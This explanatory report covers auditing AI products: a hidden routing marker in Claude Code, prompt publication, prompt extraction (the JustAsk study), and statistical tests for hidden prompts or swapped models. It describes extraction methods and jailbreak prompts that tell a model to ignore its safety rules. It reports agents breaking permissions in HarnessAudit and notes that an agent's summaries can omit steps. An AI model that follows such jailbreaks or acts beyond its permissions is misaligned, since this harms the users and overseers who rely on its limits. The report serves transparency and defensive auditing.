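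Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, said the marker was an experiment launched in March and "meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China, but resellers there provide access through their own servers. The company said in February that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A marker in the prompt could show which requests had come through a reseller's server, if the server passed the prompt on unchanged.

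Shihipar added that the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the marker. Version 2.1.197 removed it on July 1, but the public changelog did not mention the removal, according to AgentPedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026).

Critics mostly accepted the purpose but objected to the secrecy. Thereallo wrote that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe", and that Anthropic could have sent an openly documented field instead. Anthropic was already doing something similar. minzique found that the client wrote its version number and how it had been started into the system prompt as readable text, with a setting to turn this off.

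A reseller could delete a labeled field, but Thereallo points out that the hidden marker was also easy to defeat, by renaming the server or changing the time zone. Schmalbach suggests a compromise in which Anthropic tells users that prompts may include routing information without giving the details. That would have addressed most of the objection to hiding the marker, with little disadvantage to Anthropic, since a reseller would still have had to find it.

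Thereallo also argued that the marker mainly punished ordinary developers with unusual setups. The code only partly supports this. A German company that routed Claude Code through its own .de address would have got the ordinary line. The legitimate users most likely to get a marked line worked in the two Chinese time zones or for a company with a .cn address, and Anthropic says users in China were never authorized to use the product.

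### Where the coverage went beyond the evidence

China's National Vulnerability Database warned on July 8 that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 posed "a serious threat" (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). The version range matches Schmalbach's findings. According to CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026), the warning said that the software could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic, which goes further than what the code does.

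Three bits can't identify anyone. They can show that a computer is set to one of two time zones, which suggests a location but doesn't establish it, and they put the server's address into one of four groups. Schmalbach found no lookup of the user's internet address and no check for a VPN. Thereallo's reconstruction shows the client adding the user's email address, when it had one, to the same block of context. The regulator may have meant this, but the email address was in plain text and separate from the marker.

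"Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer. Penligent, a security vendor, judged that the evidence showed a failure of transparency but not that anyone had gained secret access to developers' machines. The Chinese security company Antiy reached a similar view in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, although the report is otherwise hostile to Anthropic and defends the milder phrase "backdoor risk". Antiy rated the evidence for the marker as moderate to high and the evidence for spyware as insufficient.

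Antiy treated its claims about how Anthropic used the marker as inference, because nobody outside the company has seen what Anthropic's servers did with it. Shihipar's explanation makes it likely that Anthropic read the markers at some point. It is unknown whether Anthropic blocked accounts or changed the model's answers because of them. When a developer used Claude Code with DeepSeek's own model, the marked prompt went to DeepSeek, and Anthropic may never have received it.

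Some of the errors were about timing. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) suggested that US restrictions announced on June 12 might have prompted the marker, but the marker had shipped ten weeks earlier. AgentPedia said nobody had quoted Anthropic calling it a March experiment, but several outlets had. Shihipar's March date is slightly earlier than the first public version that contained the code.

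Belanger (2026) reported in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that Alibaba had banned its employees from using Claude Code for work, citing "back-door risks". Malwarebytes noted on July 7 that Anthropic had not published a detailed account of the feature.

### What the leaked source added

Outsiders could read Claude Code's original source three months before the marker became public, because version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that developers use to translate minified code back into the original. The map gave access to about 512,000 lines of TypeScript in 1,900 files, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. It was the second such leak in just over a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

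The leak restored the names, comments and division into files that minification removes. These make it much faster to find a feature and work out what its developers intended. Medina, in *Claude Code Leaked Source Code Analysis*, used them to list settings and commands that worked in the public version but were missing from the official documentation. The leak also helped security researchers. Notebookcheck reports that the company Adversa AI soon found a critical flaw in the client's permission system.

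Full source can also mislead, because it may contain code that the vendor doesn't ship. When Anthropic builds the public version, the bundler sets some switches permanently to "off" and deletes the code behind them. The leaked source included "Undercover Mode", which removes signs of AI involvement from contributions to public repositories. According to finisky's post *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the mode exists only in the builds that Anthropic's employees use, but Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* presented it as an example of AI tools concealing their part in users' work. The criticism may still apply to the employees' own contributions to public projects. An analyst can check whether a feature shipped by searching the public package for text that belongs to it.

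The article's main finding was code that matched prompts against a list of swear words and phrases such as "this sucks", and appeared to log that the user was frustrated. Alex Kim, a developer who analyzed the leak, described it as a "product health metric" that did not change the model's answers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology replied that how a company later uses such a signal is a separate question. Reading the source code can establish what the detector matches, but not what the company later does with the results.

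A leak also covers only one version. The leaked source was version 2.1.88, three version numbers before the marker appeared, so reading all 512,000 lines would have shown an ordinary date. For later versions, analysts had to go back to the minified code.

Some reporting on the cause of the leak was also wrong. NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* (2026) attributed it to a known bug in Bun, the software Anthropic uses to build the client. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Bun was not involved, in a statement quoted in huizhou92's *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* (2026). Trend Micro (2026) found that within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were using fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories to spread password-stealing malware.

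### What the law allows

Outside analysts face legal uncertainty, first from their contracts with vendors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer terms forbid reverse engineering except where the law overrides the ban, and either company can close the account of anyone who breaks them. US courts have enforced such bans, as in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), where a federal appeals court upheld one even though copyright law alone sometimes permits reverse engineering as fair use.

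Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act is a separate risk. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Reformatting minified JavaScript probably doesn't count as bypassing, since anyone can already open the file. It is less clear whether decoding disguised lists or disabling an anti-debugging check does.

The most useful of the law's several exceptions covers good-faith security research, and the Librarian of Congress renewed it in October 2024 for three years. It protects people who test for, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability", but an undisclosed marker that works as designed may not be either. A narrower exception lets people disable the undisclosed collection of personal information about their online activities, but not for general research. Neither exception protects an analyst from a claim for breach of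 contract.

In the same 2024 review, the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful behavior in AI models. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles were account suspensions and terms of service, which an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove.

European Union law gives users firmer rights. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test a running program to work out the ideas behind it, and a contract cannot take that right away. The directive sets tighter limits on decompilation, which means reconstructing source code from the shipped program, but allows it where it is needed to make another program work with the first. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice added that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. Checking a vendor's honesty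 doesn't clearly fit either purpose, so the right to observe and test is the safer basis for it.

Leaked source is riskier to analyze than a shipped program because the analyst has no license to copy it. Anthropic had GitHub remove more than 8,000 copies of its leaked code within about a day, according to Newser's *Anthropic Accidently Leaks Code Behind Its Hit Tool* (2026).

To make the rules clearer, Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can stop a study by closing an account, without going to court. In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne published a similar standard commitment for AI research, but it binds only the companies that adopt it.

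Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer hacking. Companies can still sue, and the policy, like the copyright exemption, covers only research into security flaws. Someone who finds that a product works as its vendor intended but not as the vendor told users has no protection written for that case.

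## Publishing system prompts

A vendor can spare outsiders much of this work and the legal risk by publishing its system prompts. This would help most with undisclosed instructions, which a traffic recording can miss because the server may add text after the request leaves the user's machine. But a published prompt is part of the vendor's documentation, so someone still has to check that it is complete and that the live product uses it.

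### What vendors publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (June 2026) found that only two of the nine leading AI developers it grades, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their chat products. The seven that did not included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

Anthropic began publishing its system prompts in August 2024. The published prompts apply to Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, but not to the API that developers use. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the pages for current models give one version of the core prompt, which the apps use in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish.

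Published system prompts can omit long sections. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compared the published text with a leaked copy and found that the published version left out 6,471 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions for the search tool alone.

These gaps can make a comparison of two published prompts misleading. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 included an instruction to warn an abusive user once and then use a tool that ends the conversation. The prompt for Fable 5.1 does not mention the tool. Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about it in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, and the reply described detailed rules for using the tool. According to the reply, the rules came from one of several blocks added after the core prompt, and other blocks covered memory, web search and file creation. If that is right, Anthropic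 had moved and reworded the rule, but Willison's automated summary of the two published texts listed it as replaced.

xAI publishes its prompts in a GitHub repository. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed its contents as prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, the "Grok Explain" feature and the reply bot on X, plus the "prefix" prompts that xAI injects for models served through its API. Publishing that last item is unusual, because it discloses text that the vendor adds on its own side. The files are templates. A Grok 3 file reproduced in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* includes its lines about search and memory only when certain switches are set. A reader can see that the prompt varies, but not which version a particular user received.

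The repository was never complete either. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its personas, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The Future of Life Institute's two lists of the repository's contents don't mention these prompts.

People can learn the most about coding agents from open-source clients. When OpenAI added a command that keeps Codex working until it reaches a goal, Willison could name the two prompt files that the client inserts at the end of a turn. The client's source code does not include the system message from OpenAI's server.

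Anthropic says in its settings guide that Claude Code's system prompt "isn't published". An older Anthropic page listed the kinds of content in the prompt, such as tool instructions, code style and security rules, but didn't give the text. Outsiders can still read most of the prompt because it ships inside the client.

| Product | What the vendor publishes | Tool instructions | Subagent prompts | Per-user insertions | Server-side additions |
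|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chat apps | One version of the core prompt | Left out | Left out | A placeholder for the date | Feature blocks left out |
| Grok chat and X bot | Templates, last updated in 2025 | Short descriptions of abilities | None listed | Switches for search and memory | Prefix prompts for the API |
| Open-source clients, such as Codex | Everything the client's code contains | Included | Included if the client builds them | The code that inserts them | Left out |
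| Claude Code | A list of topics | Readable in the package | Readable in the package | Visible in a recorded request | Left out |
| ChatGPT and Gemini apps | Nothing | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

### xAI's changed prompts

xAI began publishing after two incidents in which someone changed Grok's prompt without authorization. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI did not protect its prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

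In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" on X in replies to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed another unauthorized change, put its prompts on GitHub and promised to keep publishing them there, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

Two months later, on July 8, the Grok bot on X began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompt and guessed that two instructions were the cause, including one not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Willison found that this line had never appeared in the repository. An experienced reader relying on the published prompt had therefore identified what was, by xAI's account, the wrong cause.

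Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. xAI did publish its next corrections, including a line telling Grok 4 to form its own view. The model had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. But xAI attributed those searches to the model's reasoning about who built it. If so, the earlier prompt contained no instruction that would have alerted a reader to the behavior.

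By September 2026, xAI appeared to have neglected the repository. Its GitHub page dated the last update to November 18, 2025, although the company had updated the code for Grok Build that month. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025. Either way, the published prompts are probably out of date. xAI may have left Grok's prompts unchanged since then, but it had changed them several times in July 2025 alone.

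Publishing the system prompt could not have prevented the unauthorized changes, because a public repository does not control who can edit the live prompt. Requiring a second person to approve each edit would have done more to prevent them. An up-to-date repository would, however, have let outsiders spot the changes sooner.

Even a complete prompt does not show how the model will respond to it. xAI had to run experiments, including removing parts of the prompt, to find which lines had caused the July posts. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt alone explained them, because a small edit does not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Someone who read the line about political correctness in advance might have disliked it without expecting such posts.

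### Recovering a prompt from outside

Outsiders can check a published prompt, or find an unpublished one, by recording the client's requests, reading the client's package or asking the model.

A recorded request contains the exact text the client sent for one user, including tool definitions and personal details. Anthropic says that Claude Code puts the location of the user's memory folder in the system prompt, so two users' prompts can differ even if they have the same settings. By default, the prompt also includes a snapshot of the project's Git status, which users can turn off.

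The package contains text for situations the tester has not encountered. The company Piebald AI maintains a public collection of Claude Code's prompts, which covers 27 tool descriptions and the prompts for subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for particular jobs. The company updates the collection for every version of Claude Code, according to ecosyste.ms. The package does not show which pieces of text the client will combine in a given session.

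Asking the model is the only one of these methods that can reveal text added by the server, but it is the least reliable, because the model may paraphrase, omit or invent text. In July 2025, a user reported that the most expensive version of Grok refused to show its prompt. Willison first treated this as deliberate secrecy, then found signs that the website was failing to display the text, and later added that the model might have been finding the ordinary Grok prompt through a web search. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

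Public collections of system prompts often mix text obtained by all three methods. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks* describes a collection with about 70,000 GitHub stars that includes purported prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Cursor. Readers need to know how each prompt was obtained before relying on it.

### Tracking changes in Claude Code's prompt

Once there is a reliable way to capture a prompt, someone can repeat it for every release. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, did this for Claude Code, starting with version 1.0.0. For each version, Zechner's program:

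1. downloads the old package from npm;
2. removes the check that makes an outdated client exit;
3. starts the client with the single word "hello" and records the request it sends;
4. saves the system prompt, the tool definitions and any text that the client added to the user's message.

Zechner runs each client because the stored prompts have gaps that the client fills in at startup. A website shows the differences between any two versions and checks for a new release every 30 minutes.

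Between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67, Anthropic removed an instruction telling the model to explain what any non-trivial command does and why it is running it. This matters to users who rely on that explanation when deciding whether to approve a command. The client also stopped including a list of the project's files in the system prompt, so it sent slightly less data by default. Anthropic also replaced a broad instruction to refuse work on code that "may be used maliciously" with a rule allowing only defensive security tasks.

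Anthropic did not publish the prompt itself, though release notes might mention some of these changes. If the agent stops explaining its commands, a user can compare the two texts and see that an instruction is gone, instead of having to assume that the model changed.

The method covers only what the client contributes in one simple session. Zechner found that Claude Code still refused to change a software license from MIT to GPL and suspected a rule on Anthropic's servers, but the recordings could not confirm this. An old client run today may not send the same prompt it sent at the time, because later versions fetch some of their prompt text over the network. The program also records only a default session, so when version 2.1.91 introduced the hidden marker, it would have shown an ordinary date line and missed the change.

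### What the JustAsk study measured

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an automated agent could recover system prompts by questioning models. The agent, JustAsk, questioned 41 commercial models, and the researchers counted all 41 as successes. However, they did not have the real prompts for most of the models, so they could not compare most of the recovered prompts with the originals.

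Instead, the researchers measured how closely answers from repeated attempts agreed. A program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the embeddings. One score measured how similar the answers were when the agent asked in the same way, and another when it asked in different ways. An average of 0.7 or more counted as success.

In a few cases the researchers could compare the recovered prompt with known text, which is much stronger evidence. The recovered prompt for one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to the version in Piebald AI's collection, which came from the client's package. The similarity was 0.89 between Grok 4.1 Fast's recovered prompt and the one xAI published, but only 0.671 between Codex's and the one in its public source code.

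Agreement is weaker evidence because all the answers come from the same model and can share the same error. A model trained to describe itself in a certain way will do so repeatedly, whether or not its prompt contains that description. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never gave the right one.

Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt. The researchers reached the 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs. One success was Claude Opus 4.5, with an agreement score of 0.874, but Anthropic says that its chat prompts do not apply to the API, so the agent may have recovered only the model's trained description of itself. Grok was the only model to return actual prompt text, and xAI is known to add prompts for API users. For 68% of the models, the answers consisted of a basic identity and generic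 guidelines.

In controlled tests with a known prompt, agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 (a separate figure from the subagent's similarity score). This suggests that agreement is a useful guide to accuracy when there is a prompt to find. Agreement does not help establish whether a prompt exists.

A recovered copy of a prompt could omit one sentence, such as an instruction to recommend the vendor's cloud service, with little effect on its similarity score. A score of 0.94 does not mean that 94% of the words match. The study is good evidence that prompts are hard to keep secret, but weak evidence that a particular sentence is or isn't in one. If a tester already has a candidate text, statistical tests of the model's answers can help check whether it is in use.

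### Arguments for and against publication

Supporters of publishing system prompts say it lets outsiders check a vendor's claims. The Future of Life Institute argues that undisclosed prompts make it hard for experts to verify safety claims or reproduce results. For example, a researcher who had the prompt could check whether a model's refusals depend on an instruction that the vendor could remove at any time.

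A public history also lets people ask why a rule changed. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1's prompt had a long new section against reproducing song lyrics, added within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. The same update removed rules against encouraging users to keep talking to Claude. Those rules matter to people worried about emotional dependence, but Anthropic publishes only the core prompt, so it may have moved them to another block.

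The main argument against publication is that it helps people abuse the product. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompt can reveal when a model makes exceptions to its safety rules, and an attacker can write requests to fit those exceptions. The usual reply is that attackers can get the prompt anyway. In the study's controlled tests, telling models not to reveal their prompts reduced the recovered text's similarity to the original by only 6% on average, and a much more detailed defense reduced it by 18.4%.

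That reply is strong for prompts that ship inside a client, which anyone can read word for word, but weaker for prompts that stay on a server, where an attacker may get only a rough paraphrase. A vendor could withhold a few sensitive lines and say so. Anthropic's published prompts include rules about illegal drugs and abusive users, so Anthropic evidently judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risk.

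Vendors may also want to keep their prompts from competitors, since a good prompt takes a lot of work to write. Secrecy does little to protect Claude Code's prompts, because competitors can take them from the package. The argument for secrecy is stronger for Cursor, which assembles its final prompts on its own servers. Other vendors let competitors see their prompts. OpenAI makes the prompts in Codex's client readable, and xAI released its chat prompts under a license that permits reuse. Openness can also be a selling point. ITPro reported that some experts saw Anthropic's decision to publish its prompts as a way to gain an advantage over OpenAI.

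The last difficulty is that many products have no single prompt to publish. The text depends on the model, the enabled tools and the user, and it can contain private information. In 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Vendors can publish a template with placeholders and list the conditions that add or remove each part, as xAI partly did. They could also show users the prompt for their own session. Claude Code already saves transcripts on the user's disk but leaves out the system prompt. Adding the part of the prompt that the client supplies would disclose only text that the user's machine had already sent.

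## Testing outputs for an undisclosed prompt or model

If a vendor adds instructions on its servers, or uses a different model from the one it names, the client's code and the recorded requests may contain no sign of it. Outsiders can still collect answers from the product and from a reference copy of the model, set up as the documentation describes, and test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

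The comparison has to be statistical because language models generate text partly at random. Turning off the randomness doesn't make exact matching reliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set two models to always output the most likely next word, then compared commercial services with their own local copies of the models on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and serving software.

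The tester starts by assuming that each possible answer is as likely to come from the product as from the reference. If a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the tester rejects the assumption. The difference could come from the model, the prompt or a harmless setting.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that needs only one answer from the product for each prompt. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, so a vendor would find it hard to recognize the test and behave better during it. It has four steps:

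1. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the product and *m* answers from the reference.
2. The tester scores every answer. At each position, the reference model can list all the tokens it might have written, from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' places in those lists, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high.
3. The tester finds where the product's score falls among the reference scores. This gives a rank *r* between 0 and 1.
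4. The tester checks whether the ranks from all the prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The rank is

*r* = (number of reference answers with a lower score + *U* × number with the same score) / *m*,

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose that 62 of 100 reference answers score lower than the product's, four score the same, and *U* is 0.5. Then *r* = (62 + 2)/100 = 0.64.

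If the product matches its documentation, its answer is just one more draw from the reference, and *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the ranks depart from this even spread:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *r*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest rank, and (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is where that rank would be if the ranks were evenly spaced. The table shows two worked examples with *n* = 4.

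| *i* | Even position | Ranks, product A | Squared gap | Ranks, product B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.70 | 0.3306 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.0006 | 0.80 | 0.1806 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.0006 | 0.90 | 0.0756 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.95 | 0.0056 |

Adding 1/48, or about 0.021, gives 0.023 for product A and 0.613 for product B. In a large sample, a product that matches the reference would exceed about 0.46 only 5% of the time. Product A's ranks are spread almost evenly, while product B's are all high because it keeps using words to which the reference model assigns low probability. Four prompts are enough only to illustrate the calculation, and Zhu and colleagues used 100 in each test.

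### What it detected

In one experiment, they tested for hidden system prompts. They used two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and three jailbreak prompts, which are instructions to ignore safety rules. For each combination of model and prompt, they varied the share of requests that included the hidden prompt from none to all and recorded how often the test detected it. They summarized the detection rates across these shares as a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more frequent detection. The six combinations scored between 0.858 and 0.895. Model equality testing, an earlier method that compares answers character by character, scored between 0.753 and 0.816.

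This is good evidence that the test can detect a prompt that changes almost every answer. An instruction to recommend the vendor's own cloud service would be much harder to detect, because it would affect only answers about hosting. Perhaps one or two in a sample of 100 everyday questions would be about that. The experiment also cut answers off after 30 tokens, often before any recommendation. To detect such an instruction, a tester would have to guess its subject in advance and write prompts about hosting.

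Zhu and colleagues also tested live services that run open models. Llama-3.2-3B differed from the reference in 96% of repeated tests on the provider Nebius and 99% on Novita, compared with 9% for a control copy on different hardware. Mistral-7B differed in 19% of tests on Hugging Face's service and Gemma-2-9B in 31% on Nebius, which the researchers did not count as significant. The results don't explain why the two Llama services differed, and the cause could be innocent. Model equality testing rejected the Hugging Face service every time until the researchers restored a space that the service was dropping from the start of each answer. The rejection rate then fell to 21%.

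### Detecting a substituted model

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. Cai and colleagues found that quantized copies are hard to detect from text alone. Classifiers they trained to tell a quantized copy's answers from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Model equality testing did better on large models, but it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy.

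Some services return token probabilities with each answer. These are stronger evidence because they respond to small changes in the model. In March 2025, OpenAI returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic returned none. The tester still needs a copy of the model to compare the probabilities with.

Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a test to check companies that resell access to other vendors' models. Even when asked to choose at random, each model favors certain answers, such as particular numbers from a list. The tester puts five such questions to the reseller 50 times each and compares the answers with a stored set from the vendor's official service. The researchers tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. For the four models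 whose costs they studied in detail, the test gave the right verdict in more than 99.5% of audits, and each audit cost less than five cents.

The researchers also changed the settings while keeping the model the same. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but other models often failed. With larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, GPT-6 Sol failed every time. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the reseller swapped the model, though it may be good evidence that the reseller changed something.

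In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by recording which of several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, a model calls. They tested five open models with each of three added system prompts, the shortest a single space. The models never changed, so every rejection in those 15 cases was a false positive for model substitution.

| Test | What it compares | What the reference must provide | Wrong rejections when only the prompt changed |
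|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Characters in the answers | Answers | 10 of 15 |
| Rank-based Uniformity Test | How likely the words are | Answers and token probabilities | 8 of 15 |
| AgentProv | Which tool the model picks | Tool choices | 1 of 15 |

Those "wrong" rejections are useful to someone looking for an undisclosed prompt. If a product fails a text test but passes the tool test, a changed prompt or format is the more likely explanation. If it fails both, it may be running a different model, or a prompt strong enough to change what the model does.

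AgentProv also describes a more direct way to find hidden text. Services usually report how many tokens they processed, so a tester can check whether that number exceeds the number of tokens in the request. AgentProv examined nine services on OpenRouter, and five reported more tokens than the request contained. The surplus was only about one token for three of these services, but it was 25 for another, which also failed all three tests. The method works well for open models, whose token counts the tester can reproduce. However, a provider that wanted to hide a prompt could leave the prompt's tokens out of the reported count.

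A tester who has a suspected prompt, perhaps from questioning the model, can check whether the product's answers resemble those produced with that prompt more than those produced with another. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, tested this method on 288,000 responses as a way for companies to catch rivals copying their prompts. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the method scored 0.876 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the score on one set of short answers from 0.978 to 0.547.

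### The missing reference for closed products

Outsiders can't download the models behind Claude Code or ChatGPT, so they have neither a trusted copy to run nor the full token probabilities that the rank test needs. The usual substitute is the vendor's public API with the published prompt, combined with a test that needs only text. This adds four assumptions:

- The API and the product use the same model, at the same precision and with the same settings.
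- The published prompt is complete and current, which is often untrue.
- Tools, memory and safety filters are the same on both sides, or have no effect on the answers.
- The API itself works as documented.

The last assumption is the most serious because the vendor supplies both sides of the comparison. If the vendor added the same hidden sentence to both, or replaced the model in both, the answers would match and the product would pass the test.

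The other assumptions tend to cause false alarms. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven chat products with the closest matching APIs between March and May 2026. The researchers sent identical questions to both within seconds, with memory turned off and, where possible, tools too. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 on the API. Adding system prompts circulated online did not reliably close the gap, though those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

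The gap between ChatGPT's answers and the API's changes with the model, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to ChatGPT and to the API with an empty system prompt. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT asked the user for more information in 76% of answers, compared with 54% through the API. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 52% in ChatGPT and 77% through the API. ChatGPT's unpublished instructions may explain much of this.

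Coding agents allow a closer comparison because a tester can record the exact request that the client sends. Replaying that request through an ordinary API account would keep the client's part of the prompt the same, leaving only differences on the vendor's side. The comparison would still not reveal anything the vendor does to both the agent's requests and ordinary API requests.

The tester can also compare the product's current answers with its past ones, which requires no API. Miao and colleagues spent between $0.06 and $0.96 to collect each stored reference of 5,000 answers. This comparison could reveal a newly added hidden instruction, but not one that was there from the start. A weekly test at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changed, so a tester should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

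### How much the scaffold changes the answers

Researchers can't edit a commercial agent's hidden prompt to test its effects, but they can run the experiment in an open-source scaffold. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduced TRACE, a program that changes one part of such a scaffold at a time and keeps the rest fixed. In its first use, six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with the same ten search results for each question. The only part of the scaffold that changed was a sentence of user memory, the information an agent keeps about a person between conversations.

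Adding a one-sentence memory that the user liked a particular publisher put that publisher among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. When a memory described the user as distrusting the mainstream media and developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing false or conspiratorial claims in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article.

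The publisher result makes the hypothetical cloud-service instruction more worrying because one mild sentence, with no order to act on it, had a large effect that someone reading a single answer would not have noticed. Hagar could measure the effect because the experiment compared thousands of answers and counted the right thing. TRACE isn't designed to reproduce any commercial scaffold, so it can estimate what a sentence would do but can't show that a product contains it.

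Changing the whole scaffold can also have a large effect. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a set of 210 tasks in which agents must stay within set permissions, and ran the same models in OpenClaw, an open scaffold, and in the vendors' own products. The safety score in the table falls when an agent uses a tool or file without permission, or shares information it should keep private.

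| Model | Scaffold | Task completion (0 to 1) | Safety score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Codex and Claude Code each completed more tasks than OpenClaw did with the same model, but Codex broke more rules than OpenClaw and Claude Code broke fewer. Liu and colleagues attribute Codex's lower score to GPT-5.4 taking many more actions in Codex. A tester who compared Codex with another scaffold would therefore find large differences even if Codex had no hidden prompt.

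HarnessAudit takes its evidence from logs that the agents can't see or change. An agent can return a correct and harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to use, so the final answer is poor evidence of what the agent did. The agent's summary of its work is also model output and may leave steps out. TRACE similarly hides its logger from the agent, and the logger saves every tool call and the exact request sent to the model.

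In a closed product, the vendor's client writes the transcript, usually to a disk that the agent can access through its command line. A tester should therefore also keep records that the agent can't access, such as a proxy log on another machine and a copy of the files made before the run.

### When users noticed first

In March and April 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the product had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that they were right, and traced the decline to three changes:

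- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the client kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
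- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on April 20.

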